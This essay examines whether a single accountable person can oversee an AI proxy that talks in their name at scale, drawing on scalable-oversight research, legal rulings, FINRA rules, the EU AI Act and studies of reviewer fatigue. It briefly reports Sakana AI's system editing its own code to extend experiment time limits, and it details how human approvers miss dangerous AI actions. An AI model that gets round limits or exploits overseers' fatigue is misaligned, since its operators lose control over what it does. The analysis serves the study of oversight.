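# Can one person oversee millions of conversations an AI holds in their name?

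## One person, one AI proxy and a million conversations

An AI proxy is an AI system that talks with other people, or with their AI systems, in the name of one person, such as a podcaster, a chief executive or a candidate for office. Software produces every reply, but the person whose name it uses, called the accountable person, answers for what the proxy says and does.

A company's customer-service chatbot differs from a proxy mainly in who is accountable for it. A bank can assign a team to supervise its chatbot, add a night shift and replace anyone who leaves, whereas a proxy speaks for one person with an ordinary working day. That person can hire helpers to read the conversations, but the promises are still made in that person's name, whatever the law of a given country adds. The relationship coach Matthew Hussey, who has a proxy, told McCracken (2025), in *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that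 lets experts turn themselves into chatbots*, that more people want to ask him questions than he could get to in ten lifetimes. Someone in that position will not have time to check all the proxy's answers either.

Hussey's proxy and many of the others in the news run on Delphi, a San Francisco startup. The owner connects articles, podcasts and videos, and Delphi's software answers questions in the owner's manner, by text or in a simulated voice. McCracken, a technology journalist, tried it with more than 5,000 items of his own work. Much of the old material was about products that no longer exist, and the proxy did not yet have his opinions on current ones, so a proxy can fall behind its owner without anyone tampering with it.

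Owners have some control. Delphi asks for a photograph of the owner holding an identity document, to keep people from making proxies of others. Newser's *AI Puts Tony Robbins at Your Beck and Call* (2026) reports that owners can block whole subjects. In Net Influencer's *From Printing Press to Podcast to Digital Mind*, Delphi's chief executive describes a "strict mode" in which the proxy answers only from its training material. A user whose chat gets stuck can write to the real person, according to FutureParty's *Self-Help Gurus Get Their Own Chatbots*.

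People disagree about how much control this gives the person. Gabby Bernstein, a spiritual teacher with a Delphi proxy, told The Wall Street Journal that only she could control its message. Gizmodo's *Self-Help Ghouls Are Charging People Absurd Prices to Talk to Impersonator Chatbots* objects that she has handed that control to Delphi. Both have a point, because Bernstein supplies the material and the limits, but Delphi runs the software that turns them into sentences she has never seen.

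An AI proxy differs from other kinds of AI double because it says things in a person's name that the person has not seen. When the marketing chief of the storage company Wasabi could not attend a board meeting, he sent a video of his AI avatar, which he could have watched in full beforehand.

### How much proxies talk today

Lenny Rachitsky hosts a podcast on product management and writes a newsletter with more than 1.2 million subscribers. His proxy, Lennybot, has about 100 conversations a day, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). The same article describes the "Jeremy Allaire skill", which Allaire, chief executive of the digital-currency company Circle, built with the AI model Claude from his interviews, public writing and internal messages. He first used it to draft text, then opened it to his employees, of whom there are more than 1,000.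 The number of conversations they have with it could be much lower or higher than that.

Meta was working on a bigger version of the same idea in April 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg Can’t Sit Down and Talk to All 79,000 Meta Employees* (Small, 2026) describes an AI Zuckerberg for staff to question, and The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) adds that Zuckerberg was taking part in the testing himself. If all 79,000 employees had one conversation with it every day, the daily total would be under 8% of a million.

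The largest personal proxy with a published count appears to be Hussey's, which he calls Matthew AI. Hussey says it had held more than a million conversations by January 2026, and Gizmodo reports 1.9 million minutes of voice chat. FutureParty dates its start to September 2024, so it averaged roughly 2,000 conversations a day over some sixteen months. That average is crude, because daily use may have been well above it by the end and nobody has said what counts as one conversation. The spiritual teacher David Ghiyam's proxy has exchanged 1.19 million messages with 39,000 followers, about 30 each, but this figure counts single messages rather than conversations.

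Politics produces larger numbers, though they are spread over many politicians. One of India's largest business-messaging operators told WIRED, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that more than 50 million calls used AI-cloned voices in the two months before the 2024 election, or over 800,000 a day across the country. Not every call was necessarily a conversation, but some were. Tech Policy Press' *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning Is Underway in India* describes software that phoned voters as their local leader and could reply to them. In the United States, NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports on bots that text with thousands of voters at once in a candidate's style. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns use AI chatbots this way, including the campaign of Ace Parsi, a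 West Virginia Democrat who calls himself "personally pretty against AI".

Real use is far below millions of conversations a day per person. Matthew AI would need about 500 times as many conversations to reach even one million a day, and Lennybot 10,000 times as many. Part of the reason is that people often want to talk to the human. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his AI double for student meetings, but the students wanted to meet him instead.

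Technical capacity is less of an obstacle. AI Steve, the avatar of the British businessman and 2024 parliamentary candidate Steve Endacott, could hold up to 10,000 voice conversations at once, according to Nesterenko (2026) in *Депутат зі штучним інтелектом*. That figure is a capacity, not a count of voters who called. At ten minutes per conversation, it would allow 1.44 million conversations a day. If proxies come to deal mostly with other people's proxies, the patience of the humans they would otherwise talk to will no longer limit the number of conversations.

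### The running example

Suppose a proxy holds 1,000,000 conversations a day, and the accountable person spends four hours a day reading them, at two minutes each. The person's review budget, meaning the number of conversations they can read with care in a day, is then 120. That is 0.012% of the total, or about one conversation in 8,300.

The example simplifies by assuming that the person can see a transcript of every conversation, needs only two minutes to read a typical one, and has no helpers. The person spends the rest of the working day acting on what they find. How fast and how accurately people review such material is an empirical question, and the answer could change the figure of 120 a day, but only a very large change would matter here. A person who read for eight hours instead of four would cover only 0.024%. At 120 a day, one person would need almost 23 years to read one day's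 conversations, and reading them all the same day would take more than 8,300 people.

On the same budget, Rachitsky could read all of Lennybot's hundred conversations in three hours and twenty minutes, but Hussey, a dating coach whose proxy holds 2,000 a day, could read only 6% of them. One person can therefore no longer read everything somewhere between the volumes of these two existing proxies, well below a million conversations.

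### Four things "oversee" can mean

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how human control over AI can fail, names four conditions for human review to be worthwhile. The reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and the practical ability to change the outcome. Where these are missing, approval is little more than a formality. For the person in the example, time is the first of these to run short. How much that matters depends on which of four jobs "overseeing" refers to.

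The most demanding form of oversight is approving each message before it goes out. If the person reads carefully, the proxy sends nothing they would not have said. But the other party has to wait for every reply, and the proxy can hold no more conversations than the person can read. If the person can review 120 messages a day, the proxy can hold at most 120 conversations a day, and probably fewer, since the person has to return to each one several times. Approving every message is therefore impossible for a million conversations, but it can work for a narrow class of messages, such as offers of money, as long as the proxy produces only a few dozen of them a day.

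Intervening during a conversation means letting the proxy talk freely and stepping in when something goes wrong. If each conversation lasts five minutes, about 3,500 are under way at any moment, including while the accountable person is asleep. Nobody can watch that many, so the person can intervene only when something alerts them in time. The quality of the alerts therefore matters far more here than how many hours the person spends reading conversations.

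A person who finds and repairs faults afterwards does not have to hurry. They can withdraw a false promise the next morning, though they cannot always undo dangerous advice that someone has already followed. A conversation is seriously faulty if the accountable person would have stopped it or must put it right. If the person picks conversations at random, they have about a 1 in 8,300 chance of reading any particular seriously faulty one that day. Repair therefore depends on a better way of searching and on how many faults there are. If one conversation in 10,000 is seriously faulty, there are 100 a day, and a person who received exactly those could deal with them all. If one in 1,000 is, there are 1,000 a day, and the person would leave most of them unread even with a perfect search.

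Measuring how often faults occur is a much easier job, and here the answer to the title question comes closest to yes. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one, because accuracy depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly on how many live there. Likewise, a random sample of 120 conversations is about as informative about a million as about a hundred thousand. It will almost certainly reveal a fault that occurs in one conversation in ten, but it will almost certainly miss one that occurs in one in 100,000, which at this scale still affects ten people a day. Even a good measurement does not help the people in the faulty conversations that the overseer did not read.

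### Scalable oversight

Research on supervising AI with too little human attention is called scalable oversight. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which considers how to train an AI when people can check only a limited amount of its work. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The best test would be for the user to inspect the result in detail for a few hours and say how happy they were with it. Nobody can do that for every round of training, so the trainers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under the rug passes that check but would fail a detailed inspection.

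Amodei and colleagues wanted to make better use of the checks that take the most effort by combining a few of them with many easier ones. They framed this as a problem in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. The system sees its score on only some of its attempts, perhaps a random 10%, but the researchers still judge it on all of them. In the variant they found most interesting, the system requests a score on the attempts where one would teach it most. They also considered giving the system facts about its decisions in aggregate instead of a verdict on each one. They discussed the first of the four jobs too, and wrote that having a human check each risky action runs into the same problem, because the system may act too often or too quickly for anyone to judge.

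All of this concerned training, while a proxy's owner has to supervise a system that is already talking to people. But the owner faces the same shortage of human attention, and still has to choose which cases to look at closely and what to trust for the rest.

Later work gave the term a different emphasis. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. In its experiment, people who answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the term in much the same sense. The methods it surveys include contests between AI systems, written principles that let AI feedback replace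 some human judgement, and ways of breaking a hard evaluation into parts a human can manage.

These methods help mainly when a single answer is too hard to judge. A proxy's owner can usually judge each answer but has too many to read. Hussey can tell quite easily whether he would give a piece of dating advice, but the person in the running example lacks time to read the other 999,880 conversations. Surprisingly little has been written about this problem. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no known literature addresses how to extend human oversight to large volumes of AI output. That claim is about AI systems that write code and run experiments, but it applies to conversations too. The nearest evidence comes from fields that have long checked a few items out of many, such as auditing and content moderation.

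Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats the shortage as a question of where attention should go. A supervisor may be able to follow one AI agent in detail but not hundreds, and so needs rules for when an agent should escalate, or pass a decision up to the human. Each escalation causes delay and takes attention, while each one the agent skips risks an irreversible mistake. Foster measures neither side of this trade-off, so his argument doesn't establish how often an agent should escalate. It also depends on his earlier distinction between what an agent is able to do and what its principal, the person it acts for, has authorised. A proxy that can promise a stranger a refund may not be authorised to do so, and neither an alarm nor a reader can identify the promise as a fault until the accountable person has decided which promises are allowed.

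## What the person has to answer for

The accountable person decides which promises a proxy may make. When a proxy makes a promise they did not allow, there are two competing standards for what they owe. Under the stricter standard, they answer for every message as if they had typed it, including those in the 999,880 conversations a day that they have not seen, however diligent they are. Under the more lenient one, they answer for running a reasonable system of supervision, and a bad message counts against them only if the system was poor, so they can do the job well while false promises still go out in their name. The choice of standard comes before the rest of the job, because it determines what the person is trying to achieve with the 120 conversations they read each day.

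### Answering for every message

The best-known ruling on the stricter side concerned advice from the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within a week. The airline refused to pay because it did not accept applications after travel, as explained on a page the chatbot had linked to.

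Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all of it. He also held that the correct page did not excuse the airline, since customers had no reason to think one part of the site more accurate than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

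The Air Canada decision is the usual example of the stricter standard, but it includes part of the lenient one. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to show, among other things, that the other side was careless. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the airline had told him nothing about what kind of chatbot it was. A company with good records of testing and checking might have had an argument on that point, so the decision doesn't make companies answer for everything their chatbots say.

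The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Rivers based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. A coach who sells access to a proxy has a similar relationship with subscribers, but a candidate whose proxy texts voters does not obviously have one with them.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, describes the ruling as an incremental development of older law about pre-programmed automated tools. For contracts, that older law is stricter than negligence. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute under which a program can form a binding contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what it did. The statute covers programs dealing with people and with each other, so it would also cover a bargain between two proxies. A 2024 model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations'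 trade-law commission, by default attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose. Under either text, the owner cannot escape a deal merely because they never read the conversation.

Agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another, leads to much the same conclusion. Software cannot be an agent at common law, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. But the reasoning about human agents applies to them fairly well. A principal has to honour what they authorised an agent to do, and also what they led outsiders to believe they had authorised. Giving a proxy one's own name, manner and voice creates about as strong an impression of authority as anyone could. A stranger to whom the proxy promised a refund may therefore have a right to the money even if the owner never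 authorised the promise. However, courts do not usually enforce a bargain when the other party knows, or should know, that the owner did not mean it, as when someone coaxes a proxy into selling a car for one dollar.

Two courts reached different results in 2025 on whether AI companies are responsible for their chatbots' false claims. In Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, and partly because Walters had not shown that the company was careless. In September, a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop spreading a false claim that its chatbot Grok had made about the funding of the campaign group Campact, and treated the claim as the company's own statement.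 Both cases concern defamation by a developer's general-purpose chatbot, and neither involves a proxy that speaks as a named person. A proxy's owner would probably be in a weaker position. A reader may discount what a general chatbot says about a stranger, but subscribers pay for Matthew Hussey's proxy because its answers are supposed to be his.

There is also a good case for the stricter standard that does not depend on precedent. A person who is given a false promise cannot see how the owner supervises the proxy, and loses the same amount of money whether the supervision was good or bad. The owner benefits from the extra conversations and chooses how many to allow. If they also have to pay for the bad ones, they have a reason to allow fewer or check more. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a false promise that costs as much to put right as Moffatt's. At a million conversations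 a day, that makes 100 false promises, which would cost about C$65,000 a day, or nearly C$24 million a year. An owner facing that bill would have reason to cut back even without a regulator. Many of the people affected would never complain, so the real bill would be smaller and the incentive weaker.

But the stricter standard doesn't help the person decide how to spend the day. At a million conversations a day, careful and careless owners will both fall short of it, so nobody can tell them apart by checking only whether a bad message went out.

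### Answering for the supervision

US securities regulators have worked out the alternative in some detail. Broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers, answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body. FINRA's Rule 2210 covers what these firms write to the public, and its *Communications with the Public* (Regulatory Notice 26-14, 2026) explains how the rule works now and how it might change.

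At present, how a firm must review a written message depends largely on how many people receive it. A message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a "retail communication", and a registered principal (someone qualified to supervise) must approve most of these before use. A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence", for which the firm can set its own review procedures according to risk. Firms have similar discretion over messages that go only to institutional investors, posts in interactive online forums, and retail messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products.

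This scheme doesn't suit a proxy well. According to FINRA, a chatbot's messages can fall into any of the three categories, depending on the message. A million conversations, each worded differently for one customer, look like a million pieces of correspondence, which the firm could review according to risk. But if the proxy gives the same investment tip to 26 customers in a month, a principal may have to approve it first. Counting recipients makes much less sense for a program that writes a million separate letters a day than for a human writing every letter, when a letter to one customer can do only limited harm.

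In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop the general requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. Each firm would write procedures that determine which kinds a principal must still approve in advance. For the rest, it would have to train its staff, monitor whether they follow the procedures, and keep evidence that it did both. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026) calls the proposal one of the most significant efforts of its kind in over a decade. FINRA cites AI and social media among its reasons. Firms find it hard to work out which standard applies to an AI-generated message, and the speed and volume of such messages make this harder.

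FINRA lists eight factors for a firm to weigh, including how complex the product is, whether the message recommends anything, whether it contains performance figures, how the firm distributes it, and what problems earlier reviews found. A coach could sort a proxy's conversations similarly, and check those that recommend a purchase more closely than those that repeat an old podcast. Another factor is whether a message appears tailored to a particular person, but FINRA does not spell out whether tailoring raises or lowers the risk. If it raises the risk, as seems likely, nearly everything a proxy says is in the riskier group, and the factor does not help the coach choose which conversations to check more closely.

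FINRA's figures give some support for the change. A principal has to approve a communication before the firm files it with FINRA. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had to file after first use, and found 10% of them noncompliant, sometimes only on technical points. Of the 4,501 that firms had to file before first use, 24% were noncompliant. Firms in their first year account for most of that higher rate. They made 1,295 of the 4,501 filings, and 69% of theirs were noncompliant. Among the rest, the rate was about 6%. Approval by a qualified human evidently misses a fair number of faults, but the figures don't show how much worse the communications would have been without it. FINRA's staff took three years to review these 177,000 filings, while the proxy in the running example holds that many conversations in about four and a quarter hours.

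FINRA wants new firms to keep filing widely distributed messages in advance for a year from their first filing, while it relaxes the rules for some lower-risk messages from other firms. A newly launched proxy is also a beginner, and the high failure rate among newcomers is a reason to loosen its review in stages.

The supportive comments show what an owner would have to do under this standard. In *Re: Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Gupta (2026), a specialist in the risks of financial models, argues that review is a reasonable control when a person drafts one message, but when a model drafts ten thousand, "reviewing any one of them is theater". He says a firm should instead supervise the model, testing it before launch against the claims that the rule forbids and then monitoring its output, with set thresholds that trigger escalation. People would read the messages with the most serious consequences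 and a sample of the rest. Someone independent of the business that uses the model would challenge the results.

Most of this carries over to a proxy, except the independent checking. A bank can have one department check another, but the owner of a personal proxy both profits from it and judges whether it is good enough, so they would have to bring in an outsider. Gupta also goes too far in writing that the risk is never a single message, since Moffatt lost C$650.88 through one.

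The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT, 2026) wants firms to record who carried out or supervised the validation of machine-generated messages. Otherwise, it argues, firms will assess the qualifications of "whoever pressed the button". The council issues professional credentials and acknowledges that it would gain from a rule that gave them weight, but the argument for recording names does not depend on such a rule. The public already knows who owns a personal proxy, but the person who tested the software may be an engineer at Delphi whom the owner has never met.

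Other commenters raised the more practical worry that firms can't review messages their archives failed to capture, and that they depend on outside vendors for much of the archiving. The notice also leaves open whether a firm must look at every item to sort it by risk or may rely on a documented sample, and what would make a sample good enough. These questions about sampling are the main difficulty in overseeing a proxy that holds a million conversations a day.

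FINRA accepts that some communications may get less oversight under the lenient standard, though it does not expect a material loss of protection for investors. The rules on content stay the same, which limits the harm. Messages must still be fair, balanced and not misleading, and the firm remains fully responsible for every one of them, whether a human or an AI wrote it. A misleading message is therefore unacceptable even if the firm's system of supervision is reasonable.

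Comments closed on 11 September 2026. By early December no filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had followed, so approval before use remains the general rule. In October the SEC approved a different change to Rule 2210. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reports that this change lets firms show projected returns to investors who have the means and expertise to evaluate them. FINRA first proposed the idea in February 2017, so a proposal can take nearly a decade to become a rule.

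The October change is also a useful guide to what an owner should do about software they did not build. According to Almazora, when a firm passes on a projection from an outside fund manager, FINRA expects it to evaluate the source and judge whether the available information supports the projection, but does not generally expect it to verify every assumption. An owner who relies on Delphi could reasonably do the equivalent by asking how the company tests its software and whether the results support its claims.

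### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act also leans towards supervision of the system, though its oversight duties apply to few personal proxies. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the summary in Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), those people must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, guard against trusting the machine too much, and override or reverse what it does. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article obliges anyone to read every output, but the oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

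A dating coach's proxy is not high-risk under the Act, but some other proxies might be. The high-risk list includes systems meant to influence how people vote, which could well cover a candidate's proxy that texts voters. It also includes systems that evaluate workers or help decide on promotions, so a chief executive's proxy would qualify if the company used it for either purpose. The duties for the listed uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2027.

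Article 50, on transparency, matters more to proxies now, because its main disclosure duties have applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. The provider of a system that talks directly with people must make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. For many proxies the provider is a company such as Delphi, but someone who develops a proxy and puts it into service under their own name can also be a provider. Owners may have a duty too, because a cloned voice or face that people could take for the real one can count as a deep fake, and whoever deploys a deep fake must disclose that it is artificial.

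The Act exempts purely private use from the deployer's duties. This exemption covers a proxy that arranges its owner's dinners, but not one that sells coaching. An owner outside Europe is not automatically exempt, since the Act can apply to a foreign system if people use its output in the EU.

Disclosure lets people know they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't make the answers correct, and it may not protect the owner. In *Moffatt*, both sides accepted that no employee was typing, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal still found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot.

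### Blame without control

Making a named person responsible for supervision can also harm that person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the human nearest to the failure often takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in a confusing situation with little practice in flying by hand at that height.

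In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He found that people are mostly unable to do the checking that the policies expect, and that the policies nevertheless make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms by giving them a human to point to. The second problem seems worse to me than the first would be alone.

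A check that fails wastes the checker's time, but if it also leads people to go ahead with a bad system, it harms everyone the system affects.

Passi and Singh extend the same argument to AI agents in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests such agents, they conclude that an overseer needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to step in on time. Developers tend to concentrate on the last of these, with pause buttons and approval prompts, but a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. A very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

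Passi and Singh also describe a limit that did not hold. The company Sakana AI built a system to automate scientific research and set time limits on its experiments. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A proxy that only talks has fewer ways to get around a limit, but its owner should still check whether a blocked subject stays blocked.

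In August 2026 Mitchell and colleagues added that the work wears down the person who does it. People who use an agent have to approve its requests, and after many routine ones they develop approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading. Over time they can also lose the skills they would need to notice a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared to take over as the machine does more. Much of the newer evidence comes from programmers and people who write with AI, so it may not fully apply to someone who reads conversations.

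Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate their overseers and train them to recognise fatigue. The owner of a personal proxy can rotate hired readers, but nobody else can take a turn as the owner.

### Answering for the decision to deploy

Despite these objections, accountability can attach to an earlier point, when someone decides to deploy the system and designs the checks on it. The pilots of flight 447 did not design the autopilot or decide how much practice they would get without it. A proxy's owner, by contrast, decides whether to have a proxy, what it may talk about and, within the limits of the software, how many conversations it holds. Nobody can control a million conversations a day by reading them, but the owner can limit the number, so having too many to read is a result of the owner's own decision.

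Green proposes a similar remedy for government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the case. A podcaster launching a proxy should also have to provide evidence in advance, though without the public review. This is close to what Gupta asks of brokers.

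The reply is weaker for some of the people around a proxy. An assistant hired to read 120 conversations a day did not choose the volume and may have no power to reduce it. If the owner blames that assistant for the conversations nobody read, the assistant is in the position that Elish describes. The same goes for an employee whose boss orders them to look after the company's proxy. Even the owner has no say in how Delphi changes its software, and may not hear of a change until the answers get worse. Passi and Singh would therefore divide the responsibility, with builders answering for making the system possible to inspect and steer, and deployers for giving overseers enough time, authority and resources. A contract between Delphi and an owner can settle who pays, although an unhappy subscriber will probably go first to the person whose name was on the conversation.

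An owner can also accept both standards, for different purposes, much as FINRA's proposal keeps firms responsible for content while giving them more freedom in how they supervise. The owner would have to put right every serious fault, however careful they had been, because the other person's loss is the same either way. Blame would depend on whether the decision to deploy was sensible and whether the checks were any good. Two owners might each have a proxy that makes 100 false promises a day. One tested the proxy before launch, looks for faults and honours the promises when they come to light. The other ignores complaints. Both have 100 promises a day to put right, but only the second has clearly failed as a supervisor.

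This division leaves the first owner with a hard decision, because whether a system of checks is reasonable depends on how many faults get through and how bad they are. A hundred mistaken refunds a day may be tolerable if the owner pays them. If a hundred conversations a day contain dangerous medical advice, paying afterwards is not enough, and an owner who knows the number and leaves the proxy running deserves blame however good the written procedures are.

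## How many conversations a person can check, and how well

To find out how many faults get through, someone has to read conversations and recognise the faulty ones. The running example gives the person two minutes per conversation and has so far assumed that they notice every serious fault in what they read. People in similar jobs often work several times faster than that. They also miss many faults, usually without realising it.

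### Reading speed

Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, do the most similar work on a large scale. Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral researcher, interviewed moderators in India who had to assess about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). At that pace, one item every 19 seconds, a million items would take about 667 shifts. The running example needs more than 8,300 people because they work half as long each day and about a sixth as fast.

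An owner who matched the moderators' speed of about 19 seconds an item would check 750 conversations in four hours instead of 120, still less than 0.1% of the day's total. The owner probably couldn't read conversations that quickly, though. A moderator's item may be a single image or a short post. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so they can read about 75 words in 19 seconds and about 480 in two minutes. To judge whether a proxy made a false promise, the owner needs to know what the other person asked for and what the proxy said before, and that will often take more than 75 words.

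Some moderators work at a different pace from the one Chatterjee found. Gonzalez and Matias (2024), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, cite daily quotas of 100 to 1,000 items, depending on the platform and the material. Moderators on one social media platform have 55 seconds per case, while those on a dating app have 100 seconds per profile. The dating app is probably the best comparison for a coach like Hussey, and its 100 seconds is close to the two minutes in the running example.

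High quotas also affect which cases get proper attention. Chatterjee watched moderators at work through screen-sharing and saw them take the quick cases first and leave the complex ones. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. They also relied on tools that removed flagged words, because this was quicker than judging the posts themselves. As a result, some harmful posts stayed up and some innocent ones came down. Chatterjee's interviews show how such errors arise, but they do not give an error rate.

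A proxy's owner could easily fall into the same habit. A conversation about a refund with three conditions attached takes longer to judge than one about a podcast episode, and it is more likely to contain a costly mistake. An owner who aims to read 120 conversations a day has a reason to skip the refund conversation, which they can remove by aiming for four hours of reading instead.

The work can also harm the people who do it. Gonzalez and Matias describe reports of anxiety, insomnia, panic attacks, intrusive images and a lasting distrust of other people. Companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. Nobody knows how common these harms are. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 studies that tested psychological questionnaires in related occupations and found 12 measures that researchers could adapt for moderators. However,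 the evidence had serious gaps for the regions where many moderators live.

Most conversations with a personal proxy are much milder than what moderators see. But people tell coaches about abuse, grief and thoughts of suicide, and they may tell a coach's proxy too. If one conversation in 10,000 is like this, the running example has 100 a day. If software sends the most worrying conversations to the owner, these could fill nearly all of the owner's working day.

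Unlike a moderator, the owner can write to a person in distress, which may make the reading easier to bear. Gonzalez and Matias define content review as work in which people classify harmful material but cannot intervene in the situation behind it. A hired assistant who is only allowed to mark conversations for someone else to deal with is in much the same position as a moderator.

### How many faults readers catch

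Some doctors already check AI-drafted messages before sending them to patients, which is very close to approving a proxy's replies. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) tested how well they do this. In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending.

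Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of 20 doctors missed the error in each of four faulty AI drafts. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. That is at most nine doctors per draft, so at least four of those who missed each error must have edited the draft and left the error in. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said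 they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Only five of the doctors dealt with the child's ketoacidosis. The problem with the reply about stomach viruses was what it left out, and such faults may be especially hard to catch because the reply was sensible in itself. A proxy that gives a pleasant, ordinary answer to someone in danger makes the same kind of mistake.

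The study was small, and no real patient depended on the answers. Doctors using AI drafts in practice seem more cautious. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots clinicians used few of the drafts and almost always had to edit those they used. That is only partly reassuring, since some of Biro's doctors edited faulty drafts without correcting the errors. Editing also takes time. *AI drafts for patient portal replies*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that AI drafts could sometimes add editing work instead of saving it.

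A much larger trial produced a worse result. Claude Code, a programming agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous ones, checks the agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial that compared the classifier with people.

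Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers had approved 800 of those. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, and let 110 through. Adding a human check to an automated one may therefore help very little if the human is approving things out of habit.

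Testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people and don't directly track anyone's decline. The drop fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

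There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to a proxy. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that customers could do without the permission requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. They were there to write code and the requests interrupted them, whereas an owner reading conversations is looking for faults. The trial also tested commands, and a false promise in plain English might be easier to recognise than a destructive line of code, or harder if friendly and accurate advice surrounds it. Finally, Anthropic gives no false-alarm figure for the trial, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

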